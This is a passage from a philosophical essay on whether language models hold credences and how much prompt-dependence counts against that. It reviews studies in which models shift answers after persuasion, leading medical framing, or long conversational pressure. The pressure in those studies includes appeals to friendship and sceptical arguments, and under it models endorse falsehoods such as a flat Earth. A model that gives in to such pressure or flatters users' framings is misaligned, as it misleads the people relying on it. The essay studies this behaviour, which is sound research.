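Persuasion moved GPT-5 even further than debate did. When the other model relied on facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent of its answers. Picking between two answers at random would have changed only about half of them, so GPT-5 must have been moving towards the other side rather than just becoming erratic.

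AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary of the research, opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on conservative philosophy, but later makes clear that the model's weights didn't change. The books were only in the context, so Grok 4 would start from its original views in a new context without them.

The percentages in the table include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice. For GPT-5 on the political questions, the share of such answers must be small, because only 1.7 per cent of its answers changed when it researched a topic on the web instead of reading long texts. There is no similar check for the moral dilemmas and safety requests.

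It is also unclear how much of this concerns credences. Whether to ban single-use plastics depends on values as well as facts, so a model could change its answer without changing any degree of belief. Answers and actions also often shifted by different amounts. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40 per cent of its actions but only 25 per cent of its answers. If a single changed belief caused both shifts, the figures would probably be closer, although an action can also depend on details of the task.

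### Medical questions over four turns

A longer conversation can also increase the effect of a question's wording. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, such as how effective or how ineffective it was. Another model then judged what each answer implied about the treatment's effect.

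For single questions, the answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.4 per cent of the time. Two answers to the same positive question agreed only 75.4 per cent of the time, so the wording accounts for 3 points of disagreement. In four-turn conversations, the figures were 70.7 and 78.4 per cent, a gap of 7.7 points. The gap generally grew as the conversation went on, except in GPT-5.1 and one medical model.

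The two versions of the conversation start with the same kind of difference in wording as the single questions. In the positive version, the user then says that a friend did well on the treatment and that there are many favourable testimonials online, asks the model to confirm that the treatment is safe, and finally thanks the model for recommending it. In the negative version, the friend did badly, the testimonials are unfavourable, and the user thanks the model for its warning.

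Only the first turn tests framing in the strict sense. Later turns give the model different anecdotes and leave its earlier replies in view, and seeing an earlier answer can make a model more confident in it. The single-question average also covers 12 kinds of question, most of them different from those in the conversations. The larger gap could come from the anecdotes, the earlier replies or the pressure to agree, and the comparison can't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to ask the same question at every turn.

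### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

The medical trials left some room for interpretation, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to shift answers that should hardly change at all. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* defines core beliefs as commitments on which so much else depends that giving one up would force changes elsewhere. The researchers chose five candidates: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

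Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The user then pressed the model for up to 20 turns without offering any evidence about the claim itself. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, exploited the model's earlier concessions, and criticised its style of arguing. A model failed if it endorsed the falsehood, or openly suspended judgement, in any of five runs.

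Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight models available in October 2025 give in, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

The eight successors tested in February 2026 did better. Some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship, pointed out the contradictions and rejected the user's premises, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. In a supplement to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues reported that these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in all five areas. In the later version, they report that every model eventually gave in under further argument. The user argued that a model can't check its own reasoning without relying on it, and so has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. The most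 resistant models gave in only after the user described the models' own habits of argument to them.

This improvement doesn't necessarily conflict with the claim in AIhub's summary that more capable models often shift more as text accumulates. A model could get better at resisting a pushy user while also shifting more after reading a long book.

The test checks whether any conversation breaks a model, not how often this happens. With five runs of 20 turns, each model had up to 100 chances to fail on each proposition. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test less important beliefs for comparison. A belief might be better protected than the model's other beliefs and still fail once in 100 attempts, so the result doesn't show that models give up arithmetic as easily as trivia.

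Giving way in one conversation also did not change the model's starting position in the next. Each run began in a fresh context, where the model rejected the falsehood again. The case resembles that of the patient with amnesia who forgot the atlas, except that the atlas had given her a reason to change her mind.

### Good reasons and bad ones

A person who reads 80,000 words of political philosophy may also change her mind, and perhaps she should if the arguments are good. So when a model's answers drift as text accumulates, it matters whether that text contained a reason for the change.

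In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested whether models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In separate conversations, they measured how probable a model found two rival hypotheses, how probable it found a piece of evidence given each hypothesis, and how probable it found the hypotheses after reading the evidence. Larger models' updates were more consistent with the rule. When a model updates as the rule requires, its changed answer doesn't count against attributing credences to it and, if anything, counts in favour of doing so.

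At the other extreme, someone merely repeats an assertion, and the repetitions add no evidence. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues test whether a model will adopt an answer if the prompt repeats it often enough. Judging by the title, this doesn't always happen.

The appeals to friendship in the core-beliefs study also give no reason to think that the Earth is flat. The sceptical arguments do give a reason for doubt, but it applies equally to every belief. A model trained on different text would have said something different, just as someone who learned at school that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper would believe the opposite if her textbook had said so. Few people would drop to 50 per cent confidence on hearing this, and it is unclear why a model should.

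The medical conversations fall in between. A friend's experience is some evidence about a treatment, but it should count for very little against clinical trials, and it can't change what those trials found.

Geng and colleagues' results are the hardest to classify. They compared five methods of persuasion, including giving facts, appealing to empathy and citing the views of high-status people. If the quality of the reasons mattered most, facts should have worked much better than the rest. Who holds a view can be a reason to adopt it, but it is rarely as good a reason as the facts themselves. GPT-5 changed its answers most often in response to facts, but it also changed 64.4 per cent of them when the persuader cited high-status people. Facts and citing high-status people had the same success rate with GPT-OSS 120B, 24.4 per cent, but differed with Claude Sonnet 4, at 27.2 per cent for facts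 and 15.1 per cent for high-status people.

In the reading experiments, Geng and colleagues tried to remove the reasons a text gave for changing an answer. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political question and had the models read the rest. In a test with three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the complete texts and 83 to 90 per cent after reading them with those sentences blanked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text drives the shift more than specific information does.

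That doesn't quite follow. A book that argues for caution about all social reform gives a reason to oppose many particular reforms without mentioning them, and blanking out the sentences closest to each topic would not remove that argument. In the same test, Grok 4 also changed 77 to 90 per cent of its answers when it read only the selected sentences. Either part of the text was nearly enough by itself to produce the changes, so the experiment can't show which changes had a good reason.

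*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model shouldn't, on average, defer to a user more often when it is more confident. Both stubborn and deferential models could meet this standard, so we can apply it without agreeing on how much a model should defer. It would also be a fair test for people.

### A history, or more to be swayed by

None of the three main studies tested people. Yun and colleagues had no patients or doctors for comparison, and Geng and colleagues took their persuasion methods from research on people but didn't run their own experiment on people. Sokol and colleagues predict that people given the same script would more often admit that they couldn't answer the argument and keep their belief anyway, but stress that this is untested. A person might also agree that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation. So these studies show that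 models drift, but not that they drift more than people do.

Stored memories make a model more like a person in one respect. A model that can read its earlier answer can detect a conflict with its new one and explain or correct it. But a person's history is much harder to separate from her. Nobody can give several people the same past, or remove one day from a person's memory and leave the rest intact. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that several AI agents can share, and that a developer can delete or return to an earlier version. The same weights can also run with different notes for different users at the same time.

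Memory can give a model a history and also supply more material for context effects. A person's history supplies such material too, as question-order effects in surveys show. The contents of the memory matter more than the distinction between these two roles.

Suppose a chatbot gives 0.80 for the first river question and saves that number in a note. A week later it reads the note and gives 0.80 for the second wording as well. The inconsistency is gone, but the model may just have copied the number. If the note had instead recorded that the Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long and the Dnieper about 2,200, the model should answer close to 1 for both wordings, and its answers would agree for a good reason.

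## Whether the difference makes prompt-dependence more or less damaging

A chatbot that copies 0.80 from a note may be copying a figure from another conversation. Because both conversations run on the same weights, this could be a model consulting its own records, but it could also be one speaker repeating another's opinion. Putting the chance that the Danube is longer at both 0.80 and 0.60 is inconsistent if one believer does it, but merely a disagreement if the figures come from two. So we need to know whose credence each figure would be before we can tell how much the mismatch counts against a model.

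### What would have the credence

The bearer of a credence is the thing we attribute it to. When a person answers, the bearer is the person, but philosophers have proposed several bearers for the credences of a language model.

The most obvious candidate for what holds the credences is the model itself, as defined by its weights. Keeling and Street presumed in 2024 that a model's weights would encode any credences it had. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that we talk to virtual entities, each belonging to one conversation thread. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them, which leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense.

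*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons Chalmers gives against attributing beliefs to the weights. A model is an abstract function that nobody need ever run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The first reason doesn't apply to a model that is running. The second is a good reason to doubt that the weights hold beliefs about the conversation, but a belief about two rivers can exist without changing. The third is prompt-dependence on a large scale, so ruling out the weights for that reason assumes that prompt-dependence is damaging in their case.

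The hardware is a poor candidate for the thing that has the credences, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

A thread can continue after a change of model, as when a chatbot passes a hard question to a reasoning model halfway through. Chalmers thinks the same entity continues. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over, because the new model inherits only the text and has to compute its own internal states from it. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the cached keys and values for its earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times with each cache, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original and a "language model" with the altered one.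 So the model's answers depend on a thread's internal states as well as its words, although in ordinary use the words and the weights determine those states.

The bearer might also be a character, such as the helpful assistant that a chatbot usually plays. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a character can have beliefs if those beliefs are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns". This means that attributing them lets us predict the conversation more efficiently than describing the machinery would. Not every character passes this test. When two friends play a Ruthless Queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons, we could predict the game from the characters' beliefs, but it is simpler to suppose that two players are pretending. Keeling and Street argue that, plausibly, no simpler account like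 this can replace the character in a chatbot conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin consider both characters, which exist within a conversation, and personas, which are stable sets of dispositions that recur in many conversations. On one of the views they take seriously, a mind is the machinery behind a persona, wherever that persona is active.

None of these philosophers discusses the river questions, but their views imply different descriptions of a model that answers 0.80 in one fresh context and 0.60 in another.

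| Bearer | What the two answers amount to |
|---|---|
| The weights | One inconsistent believer |
| The threads | Two believers who disagree |
| A character in each conversation | Two patterns, to be judged by how well they predict |
| The assistant persona in all conversations | One inconsistent believer, if the assistant gave both answers |

The thread view seems to remove the inconsistency only because the researcher used fresh contexts. Suppose she starts a conversation about holiday plans, makes a copy of it, and adds one river question to the original and the other to the copy. Before she copied it, there was a single thread that would have answered 0.80 to one wording and 0.60 to the other, so that thread has the same inconsistency as the weights. A thread in a fresh context begins with the question, so any view it had about the rivers before anyone mentioned them must have come from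 the weights.

If the bearer is a character, prompt-dependence is damaging only to the extent that it makes a credence worse at predicting the character's answers. Suppose we attribute a credence of 0.70 to the assistant. We would expect it to refuse the bet that is worth taking only above 0.75, and we would be wrong after the first wording. We could instead attribute 0.80 after the first wording and 0.60 after the second. That predicts both answers, but we would need a new entry for every new wording, and the result would be a list of answers rather than an explanation of them. Two answers aren't enough to show whether a single credence would predict well. It would be a good summary with two exceptions if fifty other wordings all gave figures between 0.68 and 0.72, but useless if they gave figures between 0.20 and 0.90.

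### The argument from noticing and repairing

Someone who thinks that prompt-dependence is more damaging for models than framing effects are for people could argue as follows.

1. A bearer has a credence only if something other than the wording of the question fixes how strongly it believes the proposition.
2. A person outlasts the question. If she notices that she has answered both 0.80 and 0.60, she can think again, and the figure she settles on is her credence.
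3. A model in a fresh context has no earlier answer, so it can't notice a conflict and has nothing to repair.
4. So nothing apart from the prompt fixes the model's credence.
5. So prompt-dependence is a stronger reason to deny that the model has a credence.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has made a related argument about chatbots. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a mind to persist. He is arguing against the impression that a lasting companion is present throughout a conversation, so applying his argument to credences in separate conversations extends it.

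The second premise overestimates people. Many people who noticed their conflicting answers to the disease problem couldn't resolve the conflict, and others seem to have kept whichever answer they gave first. Even when someone settles on a figure, such as 0.70, she may have formed a new credence rather than discovered the one she had. Most of our credences never go through this process because nobody asks us about them twice, so if having a credence required an actual repair, people would have very few.

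If a credence requires only the ability to repair a conflict, a model may meet that requirement too, since somebody could show it both of its answers in one thread and ask it to reconcile them. And a patient with amnesia who never learns that her answers conflict can still believe that the Danube is longer.

The step from the third premise to the fourth also fails, because it assumes that if the model has kept no earlier answer, it has kept nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish a model's activations, which are temporary states it computes for a particular text, from its weights, which encode what it has learned. A new context changes the activations but not the weights. A person likewise has passing thoughts, and knowledge that she keeps while she is thinking about something else.

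Birch likens a chatbot to a series of doctors treating one patient, each taking over with only the clinical notes to go on. Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two running copies of the same model are more like two doctors with identical memories and dispositions. Two fresh contexts would then be two such doctors with no notes to pass on. If one answers 0.80 and the other 0.60, we learn something about the knowledge and habits they share, and it would be strange to conclude that they share none.

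A defender of the argument could still reply that the weights fix an answer to each wording but don't determine which answer is the model's credence. That is true, but it seems to be true of people as well. If respondents put their answers together on the spot, as Norbert Schwarz argues, a person's long-term memory doesn't determine which answer is her credence either. The reply therefore casts doubt on credences in general and gives no reason to doubt models' credences more than people's.

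### Whether internal signs of truth survive a change of context

The appeal to the weights would be stronger if a model's internal activity still marked the same statements as true when the surrounding text changed. Three teams have looked for this stability using detectors trained on internal activity, but they tested different things.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character every time they asked about its identity. Its internal activity changed little, and the detector still tended to classify the character's mistaken beliefs as false. But for all 15 characters, the detector's scores shifted in favour of falsehoods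 the character would have accepted, relative to those he would have rejected.

Training could change much more. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version of the model that training had made broadly malicious, and falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one. Training the model on 300 answers in character moved the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. These results fit the idea that the weights hold a lasting record that some kinds of training can alter but a prompt mostly can't. The researchers caution that their detector may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

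In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, their detector rated false answers about the topic as true and true answers as false. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. On general factual questions it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, and the detector's ratings stayed roughly the same. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the ratings swung back and forth as the model took each side.

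Lampinen and colleagues think that these reversals show a model adopting a role rather than changing its beliefs. A model that had merely read a science fiction story showed much smaller changes. But if the internal signs of truth follow the role, we can't simply read the model's real opinion from them and ignore what it says. (The contrast with the Darwin experiment may arise because the chakra script contained the model's own supposed claims, whereas the character prompt only described a role. Models do give extra weight to answers that appear to be their own. The two teams also used different models and detectors.)

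Questions about the rivers are more like Lampinen's general questions than the questions about chakras. On this evidence, an unrelated conversation should not change most of what a model has learned about geography. We can be less confident of this if the conversation is about the rivers themselves.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of 16 open models with their answers. They used true statements, such as that Surat is in India, and statements about things they had invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". To test internal activity, they trained a detector to pick out the true statements, then trained it again with the invented statements counted as true. To test answers, they put 100 invented statements in the prompt before asking whether a statement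 about something real was true, false or neither. The table shows how many of the true statements initially classified as true were no longer classified that way afterwards, with percentages calculated from the paper's pooled counts.

| Topic | No longer true for the retrained detector (%) | No longer true in the model's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2 | 59 |
| Uses of medicines | 6 | 66 |
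| Definitions of words | 47 | 53 |

In the internal test, Dies and colleagues changed the detector's labels and left the model's activity exactly as it was, so the figures for cities can't show that a model's internal beliefs stay stable while its answers change. The 2 per cent means that a detector trained to accept invented statements as well as true ones, while still rejecting false ones, went on accepting nearly all the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. This is evidence that the model's knowledge is orderly, but it doesn't test whether that knowledge is stable when someone rewords a question.

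The answers did come from different prompts, but the experiment had no condition with 100 ordinary statements before the question. Well-known fictional statements, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, also made the models stop accepting 43 per cent of the true statements about cities that they had accepted before. So any long list of irrelevant claims may produce some of the effect.

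We have some evidence for a lasting store in the weights, and evidence that a conversation can change what a detector finds there. None of the three teams set out to compare two equivalent wordings. To do that, a researcher could run both river questions through a model and apply the same detector to each. If the answers differed but the detector's scores matched, the wording would be affecting how the model expresses its credence. If the scores differed too, the wording would be affecting more than how the credence is expressed.

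### The argument from separate moments

The opposite view is that prompt-dependence is less damaging for a model, because the two answers come from different states that need not agree. It draws on the philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, who defend time-slice views of rationality. On these views, what it is rational for someone to believe at a given moment depends only on her mental states then. Her earlier beliefs matter only if they have left some trace, such as a memory. Hedden adds that she should treat her own past opinions as she would someone else's.

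Part of the motivation for Hedden's and Moss's views comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine made two copies of someone, it would be hard to say which of them, if either, was the original person. But it would be easy enough to say what each copy ought to believe, given what each remembers. Hedden and Moss developed their views for people, but the views suit language models well because we can apply them without first deciding how many believers there are.

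1. Only credences that belong to the same state at the same moment have to be consistent.
2. Two fresh contexts put the model in different total states, because the text is different and so is the internal activity.
3. So a model that answers 0.80 in one context and 0.60 in the other breaks no rule.
4. A person often remembers her first answer, which gives her a reason to take it into account when she gives the second. The model can't do this.
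5. So the mismatch counts less against the model.

Without the fourth premise, the argument excuses the person too, since she gave her two answers in different weeks and in different states. If she has forgotten her first answer, which is fairly likely after a week, the time-slice view applies to her just as it does to the model. So at most, the argument excuses models more than it excuses people who remember their earlier answers.

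It also makes a questionable assumption about which answers belong to separate moments. The model gives its two answers at different times, but if its credences are dispositions of the weights, it has both dispositions all along, because at any moment one wording would get 0.80 and the other 0.60. A time-slice theorist who takes the weights as the bearer of the credences should therefore say that the model is inconsistent at a single moment. She may excuse the person, whose opinion could have changed during the week. Whether the model or the person fares better on a time-slice theory therefore depends on what we think the bearer is.

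Even if the contexts are separate, the wording of the question gives the model no new evidence about the rivers. "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper" and "the Dnieper is shorter than the Danube" describe the same fact. The choice of words can be a hint, as Sher and McKenzie argue, but it is hard to see what these two sentences could hint at. Hedden thinks that any body of evidence supports just one set of credences. If he is right, at least one of the two answers is a mistake, whether or not they come from the same believer. Other philosophers allow that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ somewhat. But those people would normally differ because they assess the evidence differently, whereas the two contexts share the same model weights and so presumably assess it in the same way.

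The argument also makes credences much less useful, because it keeps the model consistent by tying each credence to one context. We attribute credences to people because doing so helps us predict many things at once. If someone is 80 per cent sure that the Danube is longer, we know roughly how she will bet, how she will answer a quiz and how surprised she will be by an atlas. A credence of 0.80 that exists only when the question has a particular wording helps us predict little more than the answer to that question. Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' decisions fairly well from a single number per case, even when the framing changed. This suggests that we don't need to attribute such narrow credences to these models in those tasks.

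### The argument that persistence affects only the evidence

It is also possible that persistence affects only how easily researchers can find out whether anyone has a credence, not whether they have one.

1. A credence is a lasting disposition that helps to produce a bearer's answers, bets and decisions.
2. The wording of a question can influence the answers of a bearer that has such a disposition, whether it is a person or a model.
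3. A bearer doesn't need to remember its earlier answers in order to have the disposition.
4. So persistence affects only how well an experiment can separate the disposition from other influences on the answers.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference in evidence can be. Suppose that a person's answers to the same wording vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a model's do too. If we ask the person each question once, chance alone gives the difference between her answers a standard deviation of

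$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$$

A gap of 0.20 or more would then arise by chance about one time in six, even if the wording had no effect. If we ask the model each question in 500 fresh contexts and compare the averages, the figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{500} + \frac{0.10^2}{500}} \approx 0.006$$

and the gap is more than 30 times as large. The same two numbers are strong evidence that the wording influenced the model, but only weak evidence that it influenced the person.

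Persistence may help people form stable dispositions in the first place, because a person meets the same topics repeatedly and can bring her opinions into line with one another each time. A model also meets the same facts many times in training, but it learns to predict the text, much of which is inconsistent. This is a plausible reason to expect people's credences to be more coherent than models' credences. But any such advantage should show up as smaller context effects in experiments that treat people and models alike. If we count those smaller effects in people's favour and then also count their memory, we count the same advantage twice.

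People and models could also differ if a disposition to repair conflicts over time were part of having a credence. People have this disposition to some degree. In a model, it would be a tendency in the weights to correct a conflict whenever the context reveals one. A researcher could test for it in people and models by showing them their own conflicting answers. A model that corrected itself in one thread would still give the old answers in the next fresh context, but so would a patient with amnesia after she had forgotten the correction.

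This seems to me the wrong place to look for a sharp line between people and models.

### What accounts of belief imply

The argument that persistence affects only the evidence depends on the assumption that a credence is a disposition. Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief supports this assumption, though he developed it with people in mind. On his account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, the profile of someone who believes it, including what she would think and feel as well as what she would say and do. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old friend's surname might pick it out of a list but fail to recall it unaided. Saying simply that she knows the name, or that she doesn't, would be misleading, and a description of what she can and can't do leaves nothing out.

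If we extend the dispositional account to credences, a person or a model who answers 0.80 to one wording and 0.60 to another doesn't perfectly fit the profile for either credence. It may be most accurate to say that each is fairly confident that the Danube is longer, without having an exact credence. Persistent memory then matters only through the dispositions it produces. A model may also lack part of the profile for reasons unrelated to memory, since the profile includes conscious feelings such as surprise.

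Goldstein and Levinstein apply a similar standard to language models. They argue that beliefs require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They find strong evidence that models have the representations, but think the evidence for the dispositions is inconclusive, because it is unclear whether models' outputs are stable enough. On their view, prompt-dependence mainly threatens the dispositions, so a model could represent the lengths of both rivers without believing anything about them.

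Theories of fragmented belief allow more conflict among a believer's answers. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could believe all three because he used different beliefs on different occasions and never brought them together. Andy Egan argues that this division can be useful because people pick up some beliefs automatically from unreliable sources, and keeping beliefs separate can keep a bad one from affecting the others.

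Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make the role of the question explicit. If someone asks you for an English word that ends in "mt", you may not be able to think of one, but if they ask whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", you can answer at once. You have the information in both cases, but you can use it for only one of these tasks. Elga and Rayo represent a person in this position with a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice the person might face.

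These theories about people extend easily to models, perhaps too easily. The weights could be one fragmented believer, with a credence of 0.80 for one kind of prompt and 0.60 for another. But a program that stored a number for every possible sentence would also have a family of credences, and nobody would call it a believer. A fragment has to cover a wide range of questions and decisions to explain anything. Lewis's belief about the railway presumably guided his walks as well as his answers. A fragment that covered "longer than" questions but not "shorter than" questions would explain almost nothing. People can also join their fragments when they notice a conflict, as Lewis did, and keep them joined. A model can join its fragments within a thread, but only a stored note or further training can carry the result into another conversation.

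In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) offer an account of credence designed for language models. To find a model's credence in a proposition *p*, they ask it "Is it the case that *p*?" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Keeling and Street reject this ratio because it ignores words such as "probably", but Hofweber and colleagues leave those words out on purpose. They think a reply such as "I am quite sure" comments on the speaker's confidence, and should match her credence rather than help define it.

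Using one fixed question avoids some prompt-dependence by definition, but someone still has to choose a sentence to replace *p*, and both river sentences fit. If the model gives them different probabilities, the method assigns two credences to one proposition. Hofweber and colleagues don't say which sentence to use.

They do explain why it would matter. They distinguish something that breaks the norms of rationality from something to which those norms don't apply, such as a toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model that has only learned to continue text work properly if they predict the text well, whether or not they are true. So they think that such a model generally has no beliefs and can't be irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for its internal states, and then its credences ought to be coherent.

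The reason is that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate, as the philosopher James Joyce showed. To illustrate this with the river answers, we can score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that a lower total means greater accuracy.

| | Danube is longer | Danube is not longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for one sentence, 0.60 for the other | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
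| 0.70 for both | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

A believer who gave 0.70 to both sentences would do better by 0.02 whichever river is longer. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid the mismatch. That reason doesn't depend on memory, so it applies equally to a person or a set of weights that holds both credences at once.

By contrast, Hofweber and colleagues think that norms about how to change one's credences over time don't yet apply to models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that can't perceive. One might reply that text can be evidence, as it is for someone who reads a newspaper. The river example doesn't depend on whether text counts as evidence, since the weights don't change between the two questions and no new evidence arrives.

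They also see a difficulty in judging models that doesn't seem to arise for people. A model learns first from text full of contradictions and only later from rewards for truthfulness, so if its answers conflict, it may be failing to aim at the truth, or it may be succeeding at its original task of imitating inconsistent writers. People instead learn from a world that contains no contradictions. This contrast is convincing for what we see and touch, but less so for the Danube and the Dnieper, which most people know only from what others have written.
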